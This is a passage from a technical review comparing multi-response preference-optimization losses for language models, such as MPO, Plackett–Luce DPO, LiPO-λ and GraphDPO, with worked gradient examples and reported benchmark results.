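How much this matters depends on β. Gupta and colleagues list β = 0.01 for every training setting. If A's log ratio is 20 higher than B's, the implicit rewards then differ by 0.2, and A gets 55% of the push. At β = 0.1, the same log ratios would give A 88%. MPO with a small β therefore treats its preferred responses almost equally, at least for much of a single pass through the data.

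MPO adds up the preferred responses inside the logarithm. Research on contrastive learning, where models learn to place related items close together, has compared this loss with an alternative that puts the sum outside the logarithm, taking −log of each preferred response's own share and averaging the results. For two preferred responses, the alternative is the same as InfoNCA with targets of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. It has the same starting gradients as MPO in the example, but the two differ once A and B have unequal shares, because the alternative then pushes harder on whichever preferred response has the smaller share.

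Khosla and colleagues tested both forms in 2020 for supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), in which all images of the same class count as matches. Accuracy on ImageNet was 78.7% with the sum outside the logarithm and 67.4% with it inside. In the same year, Miech and colleagues put the sum inside for MIL-NCE, a loss for learning from narrated videos. Narrators often describe an action before or after they perform it, so each clip has several nearby sentences as possible matches, and some of them are wrong. With the sum inside the logarithm, the model can learn mainly from the sentence that fits.

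Preference data resembles both cases. If A and B are both good answers, the SupCon result suggests that the loss should raise the probability of each. If a noisy judge put one of them in the preferred set by mistake, the MIL-NCE form can give it less weight, but that weight depends on the model's current probabilities, which could be just as wrong. The ImageNet gap is also weak evidence about language models, especially when β is so small that the two losses stay close together.

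### No finite minimum

P is below 1 for any finite set of implicit rewards, so the MPO loss can always fall further. Gupta and colleagues show that the gradient vanishes only in the limit where the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero. Raising the probabilities of the preferred responses can't make the gradient vanish on its own, because no probability can exceed 1, which limits r_θ(x, y) to at most −β log μ(y|x). If the reference model gives A a probability of e^−200, A's implicit reward can't exceed 2 at β = 0.01. The implicit rewards of C and D can fall without limit.

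DPO has the same property, which Azar and colleagues criticized in 2023. They pointed out that if one response wins every recorded comparison, the best policy gives the loser zero probability, no matter how strong the KL penalty is set to be. Their pairwise loss, IPO, avoids this by using a squared error with a fixed target for the gap.

MPO extends the problem to mediocre responses. C scored 4 and D scored 2, but the loss drives both towards zero probability because it uses only the fact that both were below average. InfoNCA at α = 2 would stop with C at −0.75 and D at −1.75. Gupta and colleagues consider it an advantage over InfoNCA that rejected responses disappear. That makes sense if those responses are unacceptable, but a mean split always rejects something, even when every response is good.

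In practice, training ends long before the limit. Raising P from 50% to 99% with A and B fixed would require the implicit rewards of C and D to fall by 4.6 each, which at β = 0.01 is a drop of 460 in each response's log-probability. Gupta and colleagues train for one epoch with learning rates between 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the stopping point depends on these settings as well as on the loss. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports that group training is more stable with an added likelihood term, which directly rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred responses.

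### One good pick or a correct ranking

The MPO loss measures whether a single draw lands in the preferred set. A stricter requirement is that every preferred response ranks above every rejected one. The Plackett–Luce model ranks responses by picking them one after another, with probability proportional to their strengths, and MPO covers only the first pick.

At the start of the example, the first pick is a preferred response with probability 2/4. If it is, the second pick is the other preferred response with probability 1/3, so A and B take the first two places with probability 1/6. With only one preferred response, the two events are the same, so the one-versus-k loss fits both descriptions.

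The two can differ widely during training. Suppose A's implicit reward rises to 5 while the other three stay at zero. P is then 98.7%, so the MPO loss is close to zero. But B's reward is still no higher than C's or D's, and the chance that both preferred responses rank above both rejected ones is only 33%.

The exact probability of the stricter event is a sum over every possible order of the preferred responses. Writing a and b for exp(r_θ(A)) and exp(r_θ(B)), it is

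a/(a + b + W₋) · b/(b + W₋) + b/(a + b + W₋) · a/(a + W₋)

With k preferred responses there are k! such terms, or 2^k if one uses inclusion-exclusion over subsets. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, start from this event because recommender systems often have several items a user liked and no reason to rank one above another. They consider the exact formula impractical for even a moderate number of liked items and replace it with a simpler one.

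Their replacement makes k independent draws from the softmax over all the responses, putting each response back after it is drawn. It asks for the probability that every preferred response comes up exactly once and no rejected one comes up at all:

k! · ∏_{preferred} exp(r_θ(y)) / (W₊ + W₋)

In the example this is 2 · (1/4) · (1/4) = 1/8, a little below the exact 1/6, because some sequences of draws repeat a response. The negative log gives the Mult-DPO loss, up to a constant:

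−Σ_{preferred} r_θ(y) + k log(W₊ + W₋)

This loss has the SupCon form, with the sum outside the logarithm, apart from a factor of k. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is never lower than the exact loss and exceeds the exact loss by at most (k − 1) log(1 + W₊/W₋).

That bound is loosest when training goes well, since W₊ is then much larger than W₋. With two preferred responses, A and B, the replacement probability cannot exceed 1/2, and it reaches that value only if A and B have equal implicit rewards and the rejected responses have no weight. The exact probability can approach 1 even if A's implicit reward is much higher than B's. Mult-DPO therefore pulls the preferred responses towards equal implicit rewards, although the data don't rank them.

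The gradients show this once the implicit rewards have moved apart, for example to 1 for A, 0 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D:

| Response | Implicit reward | MPO | Exact ranking event | Mult-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.20 | −0.22 | +0.07 |
| B | 0 | −0.07 | −0.54 | −0.61 |
| C | 0 | +0.20 | +0.55 | +0.39 |
| D | −1 | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.14 |

MPO mainly raises A, which is already ahead. The exact loss raises both preferred responses, but mostly B, which needs raising more because it is only level with C. Mult-DPO also concentrates on B, but it lowers A slightly, even though A is the best response. The effect is mild here, and making A and B more equal might even help if it stops the model from settling on a single answer.

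For the small groups common in language-model training, the approximation isn't really necessary. Yamashita and colleagues calculate the exact likelihood with dynamic programming, storing and reusing the result for each subset of remaining responses. Their method handles any set of partial comparisons, including one set against another. In coding experiments with eight responses per prompt, it added less than 0.1% to the training time. However, the computation grows exponentially, and they limited each block that needed it to 16 responses, so a recommender with dozens of liked items would still need something like Mult-DPO.

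### Evidence from recommendation and coding

Zhu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to recommend books and films, and tested them against the full catalog. They measured NDCG@5, which is higher when items the user liked appear near the top of the first five recommendations. The all-pairs method in the table sums the DPO loss over every pair of a liked item and a rejected one.

| Training | Goodreads, 0.5B | Goodreads, 3B | MovieLens, 0.5B | MovieLens, 3B | Reddit, 0.5B | Reddit, 3B |
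|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.092 |
| S-DPO | 0.076 | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.104 |
| All pairs | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.095 | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.110 | 0.137 |

The methods rank in the same order in all six columns. On Goodreads, and on MovieLens with the smaller model, most of the improvement over DPO comes from adding more rejected items, which S-DPO already does. On Reddit, and on MovieLens with the larger model, most of it comes from also using several liked items in the loss. The gain from all pairs to Mult-DPO is clear on Reddit but small elsewhere. The lead of 0.003 on MovieLens with the smaller model could easily be noise, since the standard errors are 0.002 to 0.0035. Zhu and colleagues write that the lead grows with model size, which is true on MovieLens and Reddit but not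 on Goodreads, where it shrinks from 0.009 to 0.004.

DPO is also a weak baseline here. BigRec, which only fine-tunes the model on examples of liked items, beats DPO in every column and slightly beats Mult-DPO on MovieLens with the smaller model. These results support using several preferred items together, but recommending a film title is quite different from writing a long answer. The experiments also don't test MPO's loss, so they don't show whether the sum belongs inside or outside the logarithm.

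Zhu and colleagues could compare their Mult-DPO loss with the exact loss only on examples with at most three liked items. The Mult-DPO loss stayed above the exact loss during training, as a proven upper bound should, but there were too few of these examples for a useful comparison of the trained models. The researchers also resampled the rejected items from the current model at every epoch to make them harder, which should tighten the bound. Recommendations improved, although harder rejected items might have helped even without a tighter bound.

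Splitting responses into two sets can discard a lot of information. When Zhu and colleagues divided the MovieLens items into four levels by rating and applied their loss at each boundary, NDCG@5 for the smaller model rose from 0.065 to 0.073. If each level contains just one response, the approximation becomes exact and the loss is the full Plackett–Luce likelihood of the ranking.

Yamashita and colleagues found something similar in code generation, using a different kind of training in which the model keeps writing new responses. They applied the exact likelihood to two rankings. The first put programs that passed every test above all others. The second also ranked partly successful programs, placing one above another if it passed every test the other passed and at least one more. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 39.9% of the problems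 with the first ranking and 44.7% with the second. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 66.4% and 67.9%. How well a two-set loss works therefore still depends on whether two sets describe the responses well.

### W-MPO: weighting by distance from the mean

Weighted MPO (W-MPO) brings back some of the score information within each set. To make unusually good or bad responses count for more than those near the average, Gupta and colleagues add a term to each implicit reward based on how far the response's score is from the mean. This is equivalent to multiplying exp(r_θ) by a weight.

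The published formulas for this term are inconsistent. The main text and the code add the absolute deviation, |score − mean|, which is positive for every response. An appendix with the detailed formulation and training algorithm adds the signed deviation, score − mean, which is negative for rejected responses. The first version of the paper had the same inconsistency, defining the weights with absolute deviations but using signed ones in the modified reward.

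The deviations in the example are 3.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −3.5. If each one is multiplied by 0.5 before it is added, the starting gradients are:

| Response | Score | MPO | W-MPO, absolute | W-MPO, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −0.25 | −0.366 | −0.055 |
| B | 7 | −0.25 | −0.134 | −0.020 |
| C | 4 | +0.25 | +0.134 | +0.055 |
| D | 2 | +0.25 | +0.366 | +0.020 |

With the absolute version, A gets 2.7 times as much push as B, and D gets 2.7 times as much as C, as Gupta and colleagues intend. The signed version pushes D, the worst response, down less than C. It also reduces the total push from 0.5 to 0.076, because the added terms make the model appear to strongly prefer A and B already. The code uses absolute deviations, so the reported results presumably do too, but anyone who implemented W-MPO from the appendix would train a different model.

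Even absolute weighting doesn't favor every outlier. It reliably emphasizes an isolated bad response but de-emphasizes an isolated good one. With scores of 9, 4, 4 and 3, the top response is alone in the preferred set. Plain MPO gives it a starting gradient of −0.75, and the weight of 0.5 reduces this to −0.45. A larger weight raises P, which shrinks the gradient, and there are no other preferred responses whose share of the upward push it could take. With scores of 8, 7, 7 and 2, weighting increases the downward push on the last response from 0.25 to 0.55.

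The weights also make W-MPO somewhat more sensitive to the judge's scores. If B's score changes from 6 to 8, its starting gradient goes from −0.08 to −0.20, whereas in plain MPO it stays at −0.25. B moves up in both cases, so W-MPO is less fragile than InfoNCA in the same example. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that biased scores could affect both the weights and the division into sets.

It is unclear how strong the weighting was in the experiments. The code divides the deviation by a constant α and multiplies it by β, so the effective weight is β/α. One part of the appendix recommends α = 10, which at β = 0.01 would give a weight of 0.001 and make W-MPO practically identical to MPO. Another part reports that α = 0.1 works best, which gives a weight of 0.1. The two agree if the 10 is meant as a multiplier and the 0.1 as a divisor. At a weight of 0.1, A would get only 22% more push than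 B, so the weighting would be much gentler than in the table.

The strength does seem to matter, since the length-controlled win rate in the same ablation ranged from 14.4% to 20.3% across values of α. But the weights only multiply each exp(r_θ) by a fixed number, so the loss still has no finite minimum and still drives every rejected response towards zero probability.

### Margins as an alternative

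Absolute weights have no effect when there are only two responses. The mean is then halfway between the two scores, so both responses get the same weight and the weights cancel. W-MPO becomes ordinary DPO, which does not use the size of the score difference.

Methods that use a margin do take that size into account. DPO with an offset, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, subtracts an amount from the gap between the implicit rewards before applying the DPO loss:

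−log σ(r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l) − offset)

The offset grows with the difference between the scores, so a clearly better response needs a larger gap before the training signal weakens. For a pair, the signed version of W-MPO instead adds the weighted score difference to the gap, so the model learns least from the clearest comparisons.

Reward-aware preference optimization, which NVIDIA used in 2024 to train Nemotron-4 340B, instead uses the score difference, multiplied by a constant, as a target for the gap. The form NVIDIA used is InfoNCA with two responses, where the constant is 1/α. It is the only loss in this comparison that is minimized at a finite gap.

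The table shows the starting push on the better response, with score differences multiplied by 0.5 wherever a method uses them:

| Loss | Scores 9 and 2 | Scores 9 and 8.9 | Finite minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| W-MPO, absolute | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| W-MPO, signed | 0.03 | 0.49 | no |
| DPO with an offset | 0.97 | 0.51 | no |
| Reward-aware preference optimization | 0.47 | 0.01 | yes |

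When two responses have nearly equal scores, the reward-aware loss pushes them apart much less than the other losses do. This helps if the judge's scores are noisy, because a difference of 0.1 may not reflect a real difference in quality. The offset version still pushes the two responses apart about as hard as DPO does.

Margins don't extend neatly to sets. The natural approach is to subtract the signed deviation from each implicit reward instead of adding it. At a weight of 0.5, this gives starting gradients of −0.25 for A, −0.68 for B, +0.25 for C and +0.68 for D. D now gets a stronger downward push than C, as it should, but B gets a stronger upward push than A. The cause is again the sum inside the logarithm, which gives most of the upward push to the preferred response with the highest adjusted reward. Subtracting the deviation lowers A's adjusted reward more than B's, so B gets most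 of that push.

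## Learning from rankings and from every pair

MPO treats A and B alike, although A scored higher. A ranking keeps their order but not the size of the gap between their scores. The Plackett–Luce model turns a ranking into a series of choices, and the main alternative breaks it into pairs.

### The Plackett–Luce form of DPO

Number the responses from best to worst, y_1 to y_K. If each response's strength is exp(r), the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking is

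∏_{k=1}^{K−1} exp(r(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r(x, y_j))

The product stops at K − 1 because the last pick has only one candidate.

DPO's formula for the reward is r(x, y) = α log(π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)) + α log Z(x), so exp(r(x, y)) = Z(x)^α · (π*(y|x)/μ(y|x))^α. Stage k of the product is then

Z(x)^α · (π*(y_k|x)/μ(y_k|x))^α / [Z(x)^α · Σ_{j=k}^{K} (π*(y_j|x)/μ(y_j|x))^α]

and Z(x)^α cancels. The set of candidates shrinks from stage to stage, but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels every time. Putting π_θ in the place of π* gives the loss

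−Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log [exp(r_θ(y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r_θ(y_j))]

With two responses, this ranking loss is the DPO loss. With more, it is a sum of one-versus-k losses. In the example, these compare A with B, C and D, then B with C and D, then C with D. Rafailov and colleagues described the ranking loss when they introduced DPO, but did not test it.

At each stage, every remaining response gets a gradient equal to its share of the softmax, and the winner's gradient is lower by 1. At the start of training the shares are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, so the gradients are:

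- A: 1/4 − 1 = −0.75
- B: 1/4 + 1/3 − 1 = −0.42
- C: 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 − 1 = +0.08
- D: 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = +1.08

B now gets a clear upward push, a little over half as strong as A's. D loses at every stage, and the loss function pushes it down 13 times as hard as it pushes C.

### DPO on every pair

The simplest way to use all six pairs is to average the DPO loss over them. Each pair then starts with a sixth of DPO's usual gradient, or about −0.083 for the winner and +0.083 for the loser. A wins three pairs, B wins two and loses one, C wins one and loses two, and D loses all three. Adding these up gives them starting gradients of −0.25, −0.08, +0.08 and +0.25.

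Neither loss has a finite minimum when the order is strict, and the same is true of DPO on one pair. Using all six pairs brought no gain in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| DPO, best against random (average) | −0.50 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| One-versus-k | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| InfoNCA, α = 2 | −0.43 | 0.00 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
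| MPO | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| W-MPO, absolute, weight 0.5 | −0.37 | −0.13 | +0.13 | +0.37 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | −0.75 | −0.42 | +0.08 | +1.08 |
| DPO, average of all pairs | −0.25 | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.25 |

The optimizers used for language models mostly rescale gradients, so the ratios between values in a row matter more than the values' overall size. Judged by these ratios, all-pairs DPO and W-MPO start in nearly the same direction, even though all-pairs DPO uses only the order of the responses and W-MPO uses score deviations.

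### RRHF and PRO

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed a loss over several responses in *RRHF*, a month before DPO appeared. RRHF scores each response by its average log-probability per token, with no reference model. For every pair in which the worse response has the higher average, the loss adds the difference between the two averages. Pairs in the right order add nothing, however small the gap. A second term fine-tunes the model on the best response.

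If only A and B were in the wrong order, the ranking term would give −1 to A, +1 to B, and 0 to C and D. Once all four were in order, the model would be trained only to imitate A.

Yuan and colleagues found that RRHF performed about as well as PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for human feedback. Human judges preferred RRHF's answer in 27 comparisons and PPO's in 25, with 48 ties. The RRHF-trained model's average reward was close to that of the best of four samples from the starting model, so RRHF may mostly teach a model to imitate its own best answers.

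*Preference Ranking Optimization* (PRO) uses the same average log-probabilities in the Plackett–Luce loss and adds fine-tuning on the best response. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, tested it on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They extended human-labelled pairs to rankings of three by adding a response from either ChatGPT or Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model. The table gives the average score from a reward model they did not use in training.

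| Training data | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 52.75 | 52.25 | 55.35 |
| Pairs plus an Alpaca response | 59.27 | 55.39 | 58.72 |
| Pairs plus a ChatGPT response | 64.10 | 63.12 | 67.97 |

PRO leads DPO by 2.6 points even on the original pairs, where its ranking loss has a single stage, so its lead can't come only from rankings. With three responses, PRO is slightly behind DPO in one case and well ahead in the other. The stages after the first mattered much less than better responses did. When Song and colleagues removed those stages, PRO's score fell by only 0.6 points with Alpaca responses and 0.2 with ChatGPT responses.

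They also found that rankings of up to five responses generally improved the results. But the weight on fine-tuning is 0.05 · (l − 1)² for a ranking of length l, so it rises from 0.05 with two responses to 0.8 with five. The longer rankings therefore also trained the model more strongly to imitate the best response.

PRO also uses the sizes of the scores. At each stage, it multiplies a losing response's average log-probability by its score gap to the winner, to weaken the push on near-ties. In the published formula, a smaller gap weakens the push only when gaps are already small. For a gap g and an average log-probability r, the push is proportional to g · exp(g · r), which peaks at g = 1/|r|. At r = −1.5, the push is more than twice as strong for a gap of 0.5 as for a gap of 2. In the ablations, removing the score-gap weighting changed the evaluation score by less than half a point, as long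 as the fine-tuning term remained.

### LiPO and its lambda weights

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed from learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is all-pairs DPO with a weight on each pair:

|2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| · |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|

Here ψ is a response's label between 0 and 1, and τ is its position when responses are ranked by the model's current implicit rewards. The weight is the amount a standard measure of ranking quality would change if the two responses swapped places. A pair gets more weight when its labels are far apart and when one response is near the top of the ranking.

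If the labels are the example's scores divided by ten and the model already ranks the four responses correctly, the pair A–D gets 44% of the total weight, B–C gets 4% and C–D gets 1%. The three pairs that include A get 84% together. LiPO-λ has no fixed starting gradients to put in the earlier table, because all four implicit rewards are equal at the start, so the positions depend on how the code breaks ties.

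The main experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 model, which wrote eight responses to each prompt. A larger reward model compared every pair of responses, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. The table shows how often PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

| Loss, eight responses | Reddit summaries (%) | Helpful dialogue (%) |
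|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 point. Plackett–Luce is no better than all-pairs DPO here, and LiPO-λ has a clear lead only on dialogue. Human raters favored LiPO-λ more strongly on summaries, choosing its answer as the best of three in 40% of cases, compared with 19% for all-pairs DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce. On dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ in 27% of cases and the other two in 20% each.

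Liu, Qin and colleagues identify this softmax loss with InfoNCA, but they computed its targets by dividing each label by the total instead of applying a softmax with a temperature. For scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, that gives targets of 0.41, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.09, which are close to InfoNCA's targets at α = 5. Chen and colleagues used a much sharper target, so the poor softmax result is weak evidence about their version of InfoNCA.

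The baseline in these experiments already trains on every pair. In a separate test that varied the number of responses, most losses improved with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the list grew. LiPO-λ also came first in a test on human rankings of three responses, with 27.1% against 25.5% for DPO, but the test had 155 validation prompts, so that lead amounts to two or three answers.

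### Ranked choice models

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) treats each set of responses as a menu from which a judge picks the best one or the top k. Any statistical model of such choices gives a training loss. One of the paper's two models gives familiar losses, namely the one-versus-k loss for a single pick and the first k stages of Plackett–Luce for the top k.

Their other model, Mallows-RMJ, depends only on positions in an underlying ranking. The chance that a judge picks a response falls by a constant factor φ for each better response on the menu. With four responses and φ = 0.5, the chances are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, however close the responses are in quality. For a single pick, the smoothed loss is

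−log φ · Σ_l σ(r_θ(y_l) − r_θ(y_w))

where the sum covers all the rejected responses and a separate estimate sets φ for each prompt. The sum is a soft count of how many responses the model places above the preferred one. DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, whereas this loss pushes hardest when two implicit rewards are equal and almost gives up on large errors. That is useful if large errors are mostly bad labels.

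For the top two of four, the loss becomes

−log φ · [3σ(r_θ(B) − r_θ(A)) + σ(r_θ(C) − r_θ(B)) + σ(r_θ(D) − r_θ(B))]

Without the factor −log φ, the starting gradients are −0.75 for A and +0.25 for each of the others, including B. A single pick and a full ranking give exactly the same starting gradients, because each response below the first loses slightly more from the comparison above it than it gains from those below. The ranking's length matters only after the implicit rewards have moved apart.

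Tang and Feng used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to sample five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then ranked the responses with a reward model. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results.

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| One-versus-k | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
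| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, single pick | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

The top-two Mallows loss beats DPO by 12.8 points in raw win rate but only 0.7 points after the length adjustment, so longer answers probably explain much of the gain. On Arena-Hard, it leads DPO by 4.6 points, and the Mallows loss still leads by 3.9 points when it trains on one pair, so the shape of the loss seems to matter more in this experiment than the extra responses.

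Ranking more than two of the five responses made little difference. Arena-Hard scores were 37.7% for ranking the top three and 37.4% for the top four, with intervals of about ±2 points. Tang and Feng suggest that judges find it harder to order the lower-ranked responses.

Results on other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than the top-two Mallows loss, 58.0% to 55.6%. On Mistral-7B, the Mallows loss was ahead, 29.6% to 23.3%, but the two were level on Arena-Hard. RRHF did poorly in the Llama experiment, with a length-controlled win rate of 31.0%. Its AlpacaEval figures, including the standard errors, are identical to those of another method in the same table, so one row may be a copying mistake.

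### Ranked f-divergences

An f-divergence, such as the KL divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, use a ranking to define one distribution of preferred responses and another of less-preferred ones. Their method, f-RPO, trains the implicit rewards to distinguish between the two.

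The middle responses belong to both the preferred and less-preferred distributions. The response at rank i becomes the preferred example with probability proportional to K − i, and a response at a lower rank j becomes its counterpart with probability proportional to j − i. In the example, the preferred distribution gives A, B and C weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the less-preferred distribution gives B, C and D weights of 0.08, 0.28 and 0.64.

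One version uses the reverse KL divergence. For a response with preferred weight p and less-preferred weight q, its loss is p · exp(−r_θ) + q · r_θ. The starting gradients are q − p, which gives −0.50, −0.25, +0.11 and +0.64 for A, B, C and D. These are nearly proportional to Plackett–Luce's. Because each response has its own term, the loss fixes the level of each implicit reward as well as the gaps between them. If the implicit rewards could move freely, B's would settle at 1.39 and C's at −0.51, while A's would rise and D's would fall without limit.

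Haldar and colleagues trained base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on rankings of five responses from five other models. They first tested whether a trained model's likelihoods put fixed responses in the right order. With the same number of training steps, Plackett–Luce DPO reached a rank correlation of 0.113 on the smallest Qwen model, compared with 0.100 for pairwise DPO and 0.165 for reverse-KL f-RPO. On two other models, Plackett–Luce DPO led pairwise DPO by only 0.005.

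They also had GPT-4.1-mini compare each trained model's answers with those of its own base model. Another version of f-RPO, which uses total variation distance, won 81% of the time on Qwen 1.5B and 55% on Llama 8B. Plackett–Luce DPO won 57% and 49% on the same models. A 49% win rate against a model with no instruction training suggests that Plackett–Luce DPO was a weak baseline, and the comparison does not include pairwise DPO. The researchers kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighboring scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about near-ties.

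### GraphDPO: ties and partial orders

Many tasks don't produce full rankings. If five of eight answers to a math problem are correct, there is no reason to rank one correct answer above another, but Plackett–Luce requires an order. If A and B were both correct and C and D both wrong, it would push D down 13 times as hard as C, only because D came last in the list.

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphDPO, which draws an arrow from each response to every response it beats and none between ties. Each response that beats at least one other gets its own one-versus-k loss against only the responses it beats, and GraphDPO averages these losses. When the responses are strictly ordered from best to worst, this average equals the Plackett–Luce loss divided by K − 1.

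With A and B tied above C and D, GraphDPO's starting gradients are −0.33, −0.33, +0.33 and +0.33, the same proportions as in MPO. The two methods differ later in training. If A's implicit reward has risen to 5 and the others are still zero, MPO gives B a gradient of only about −0.0001. GraphDPO has a separate term for B, so B's gradient is still −0.33. That term does not include A, so GraphDPO, unlike Mult-DPO, does not push the rewards of A and B to be equal.

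Liu, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters on eight fresh samples per prompt. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K (school math problems), MATH-500 (competition problems) and APPS (programming problems).

| Loss | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | APPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| Plackett–Luce (listed as PRO) | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
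| LiPO-λ | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| MPO | 89.98 | 84.50 | 67.72 |
| Weighted version (listed as SWEPO) | 91.29 | 85.00 | 67.38 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |

GraphDPO beats DPO by about 5 points on each benchmark, but most of that advantage disappears when Plackett–Luce ranks the same eight samples. This is good evidence that ordering tied responses arbitrarily does harm. The two math benchmarks label responses only as right or wrong, so GraphDPO has just two levels there. APPS allows more levels because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others, but only 17.8% of prompts produced three or more.

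DPO on every untied pair would be a useful baseline, but it is missing. It would also ignore ties. LiPO-λ does too, since it sums only over pairs with different labels, although Liu, Sun and colleagues describe it as requiring a strict order. LiPO-λ still scored 2 to 4 points below GraphDPO, so ignoring ties may not fully explain GraphDPO's advantage.

GraphDPO reached 88.78% on GSM8K with two samples per prompt and 92.04% with four, which was most of the gain from two samples to eight. Another version also ranks a verified solution above all the samples and scores slightly higher, but the other methods in the table did not get that extra information.

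### What each loss needs from the labels

Suppose the judge confuses the two middle responses and gives B a 4 and C a 7. The table shows B's starting gradient under the correct and mistaken scores, and how each loss handles a tie between B and C.

| Loss | Labels needed | B, correct | B, mistake | If B and C tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-k | the best response | +0.25 | +0.25 | no effect |
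| Mallows-RMJ, top two | the best two, in order | +0.25 | +0.25 | picks one arbitrarily |
| MPO | two sets | −0.25 | +0.25 | puts both in one set |
| InfoNCA, α = 2 | numerical scores | 0.00 | +0.19 | gives both the same target |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | a full order | −0.42 | +0.08 | orders them arbitrarily |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | a full order | −0.25 | +0.11 | orders them arbitrarily |
| DPO, all pairs | an order, ties allowed | −0.08 | +0.08 | skips the pair |
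| GraphDPO, strict order | an order, ties allowed | −0.14 | +0.03 | skips the comparison |

This mistake does not affect the one-versus-k loss, because that loss ignores the order below the top, but for the same reason it always pushes B down. The mistake has the largest effect on MPO, relative to its push on A, because it puts responses in the wrong sets. It affects Plackett–Luce, all-pairs DPO and GraphDPO equally once their gradients are on the same scale. LiPO-λ needs numerical labels, but it limits the effect by giving the middle pair little weight.

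### Training on noisy rankings

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) modifies the Plackett–Luce loss to protect against wrong rankings. It gives the loss for the observed ranking a weight of 1 − ρ and the highest loss for any possible ranking a weight of ρ.

Sorting the responses from lowest implicit reward to highest is enough to find that worst ranking. The Plackett–Luce loss is the sum over stages of the log of the remaining responses' total weight, minus the sum of all the implicit rewards. Only the first sum depends on the order, and it is largest when the responses with high implicit rewards remain as long as possible.

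With two responses, the method stops the gap from growing without limit, because the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 1 − ρ, which is a gap of 2.9 at ρ = 0.05.

To test it, Wu and colleagues corrupted the UltraFeedback rankings in two ways. In one, they swapped the two neighboring responses with the closest scores, and in the other, they moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They then measured how well a model ordered held-out responses using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for a random order and −1 for a reversed one. The results are for Qwen3-8B.

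| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest pair swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Closest pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

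Swapping near-ties does surprisingly little damage, even when it is done in every ranking, but putting a wrong response at the top of every ranking ruins all four methods. This fits the structure of the loss, in which the top response appears in only one stage but is preferred there to all the others. The robust version helps modestly at ρ = 0.05 but is worse than plain Plackett–Luce in every row at ρ = 0.10.

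Plackett–Luce beats DPO throughout this table, but DPO did better on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, by 0.298 to 0.288 on clean rankings and by 0.261 to 0.244 when every closest pair was swapped. Also, a model that orders fixed responses correctly does not necessarily write good ones.

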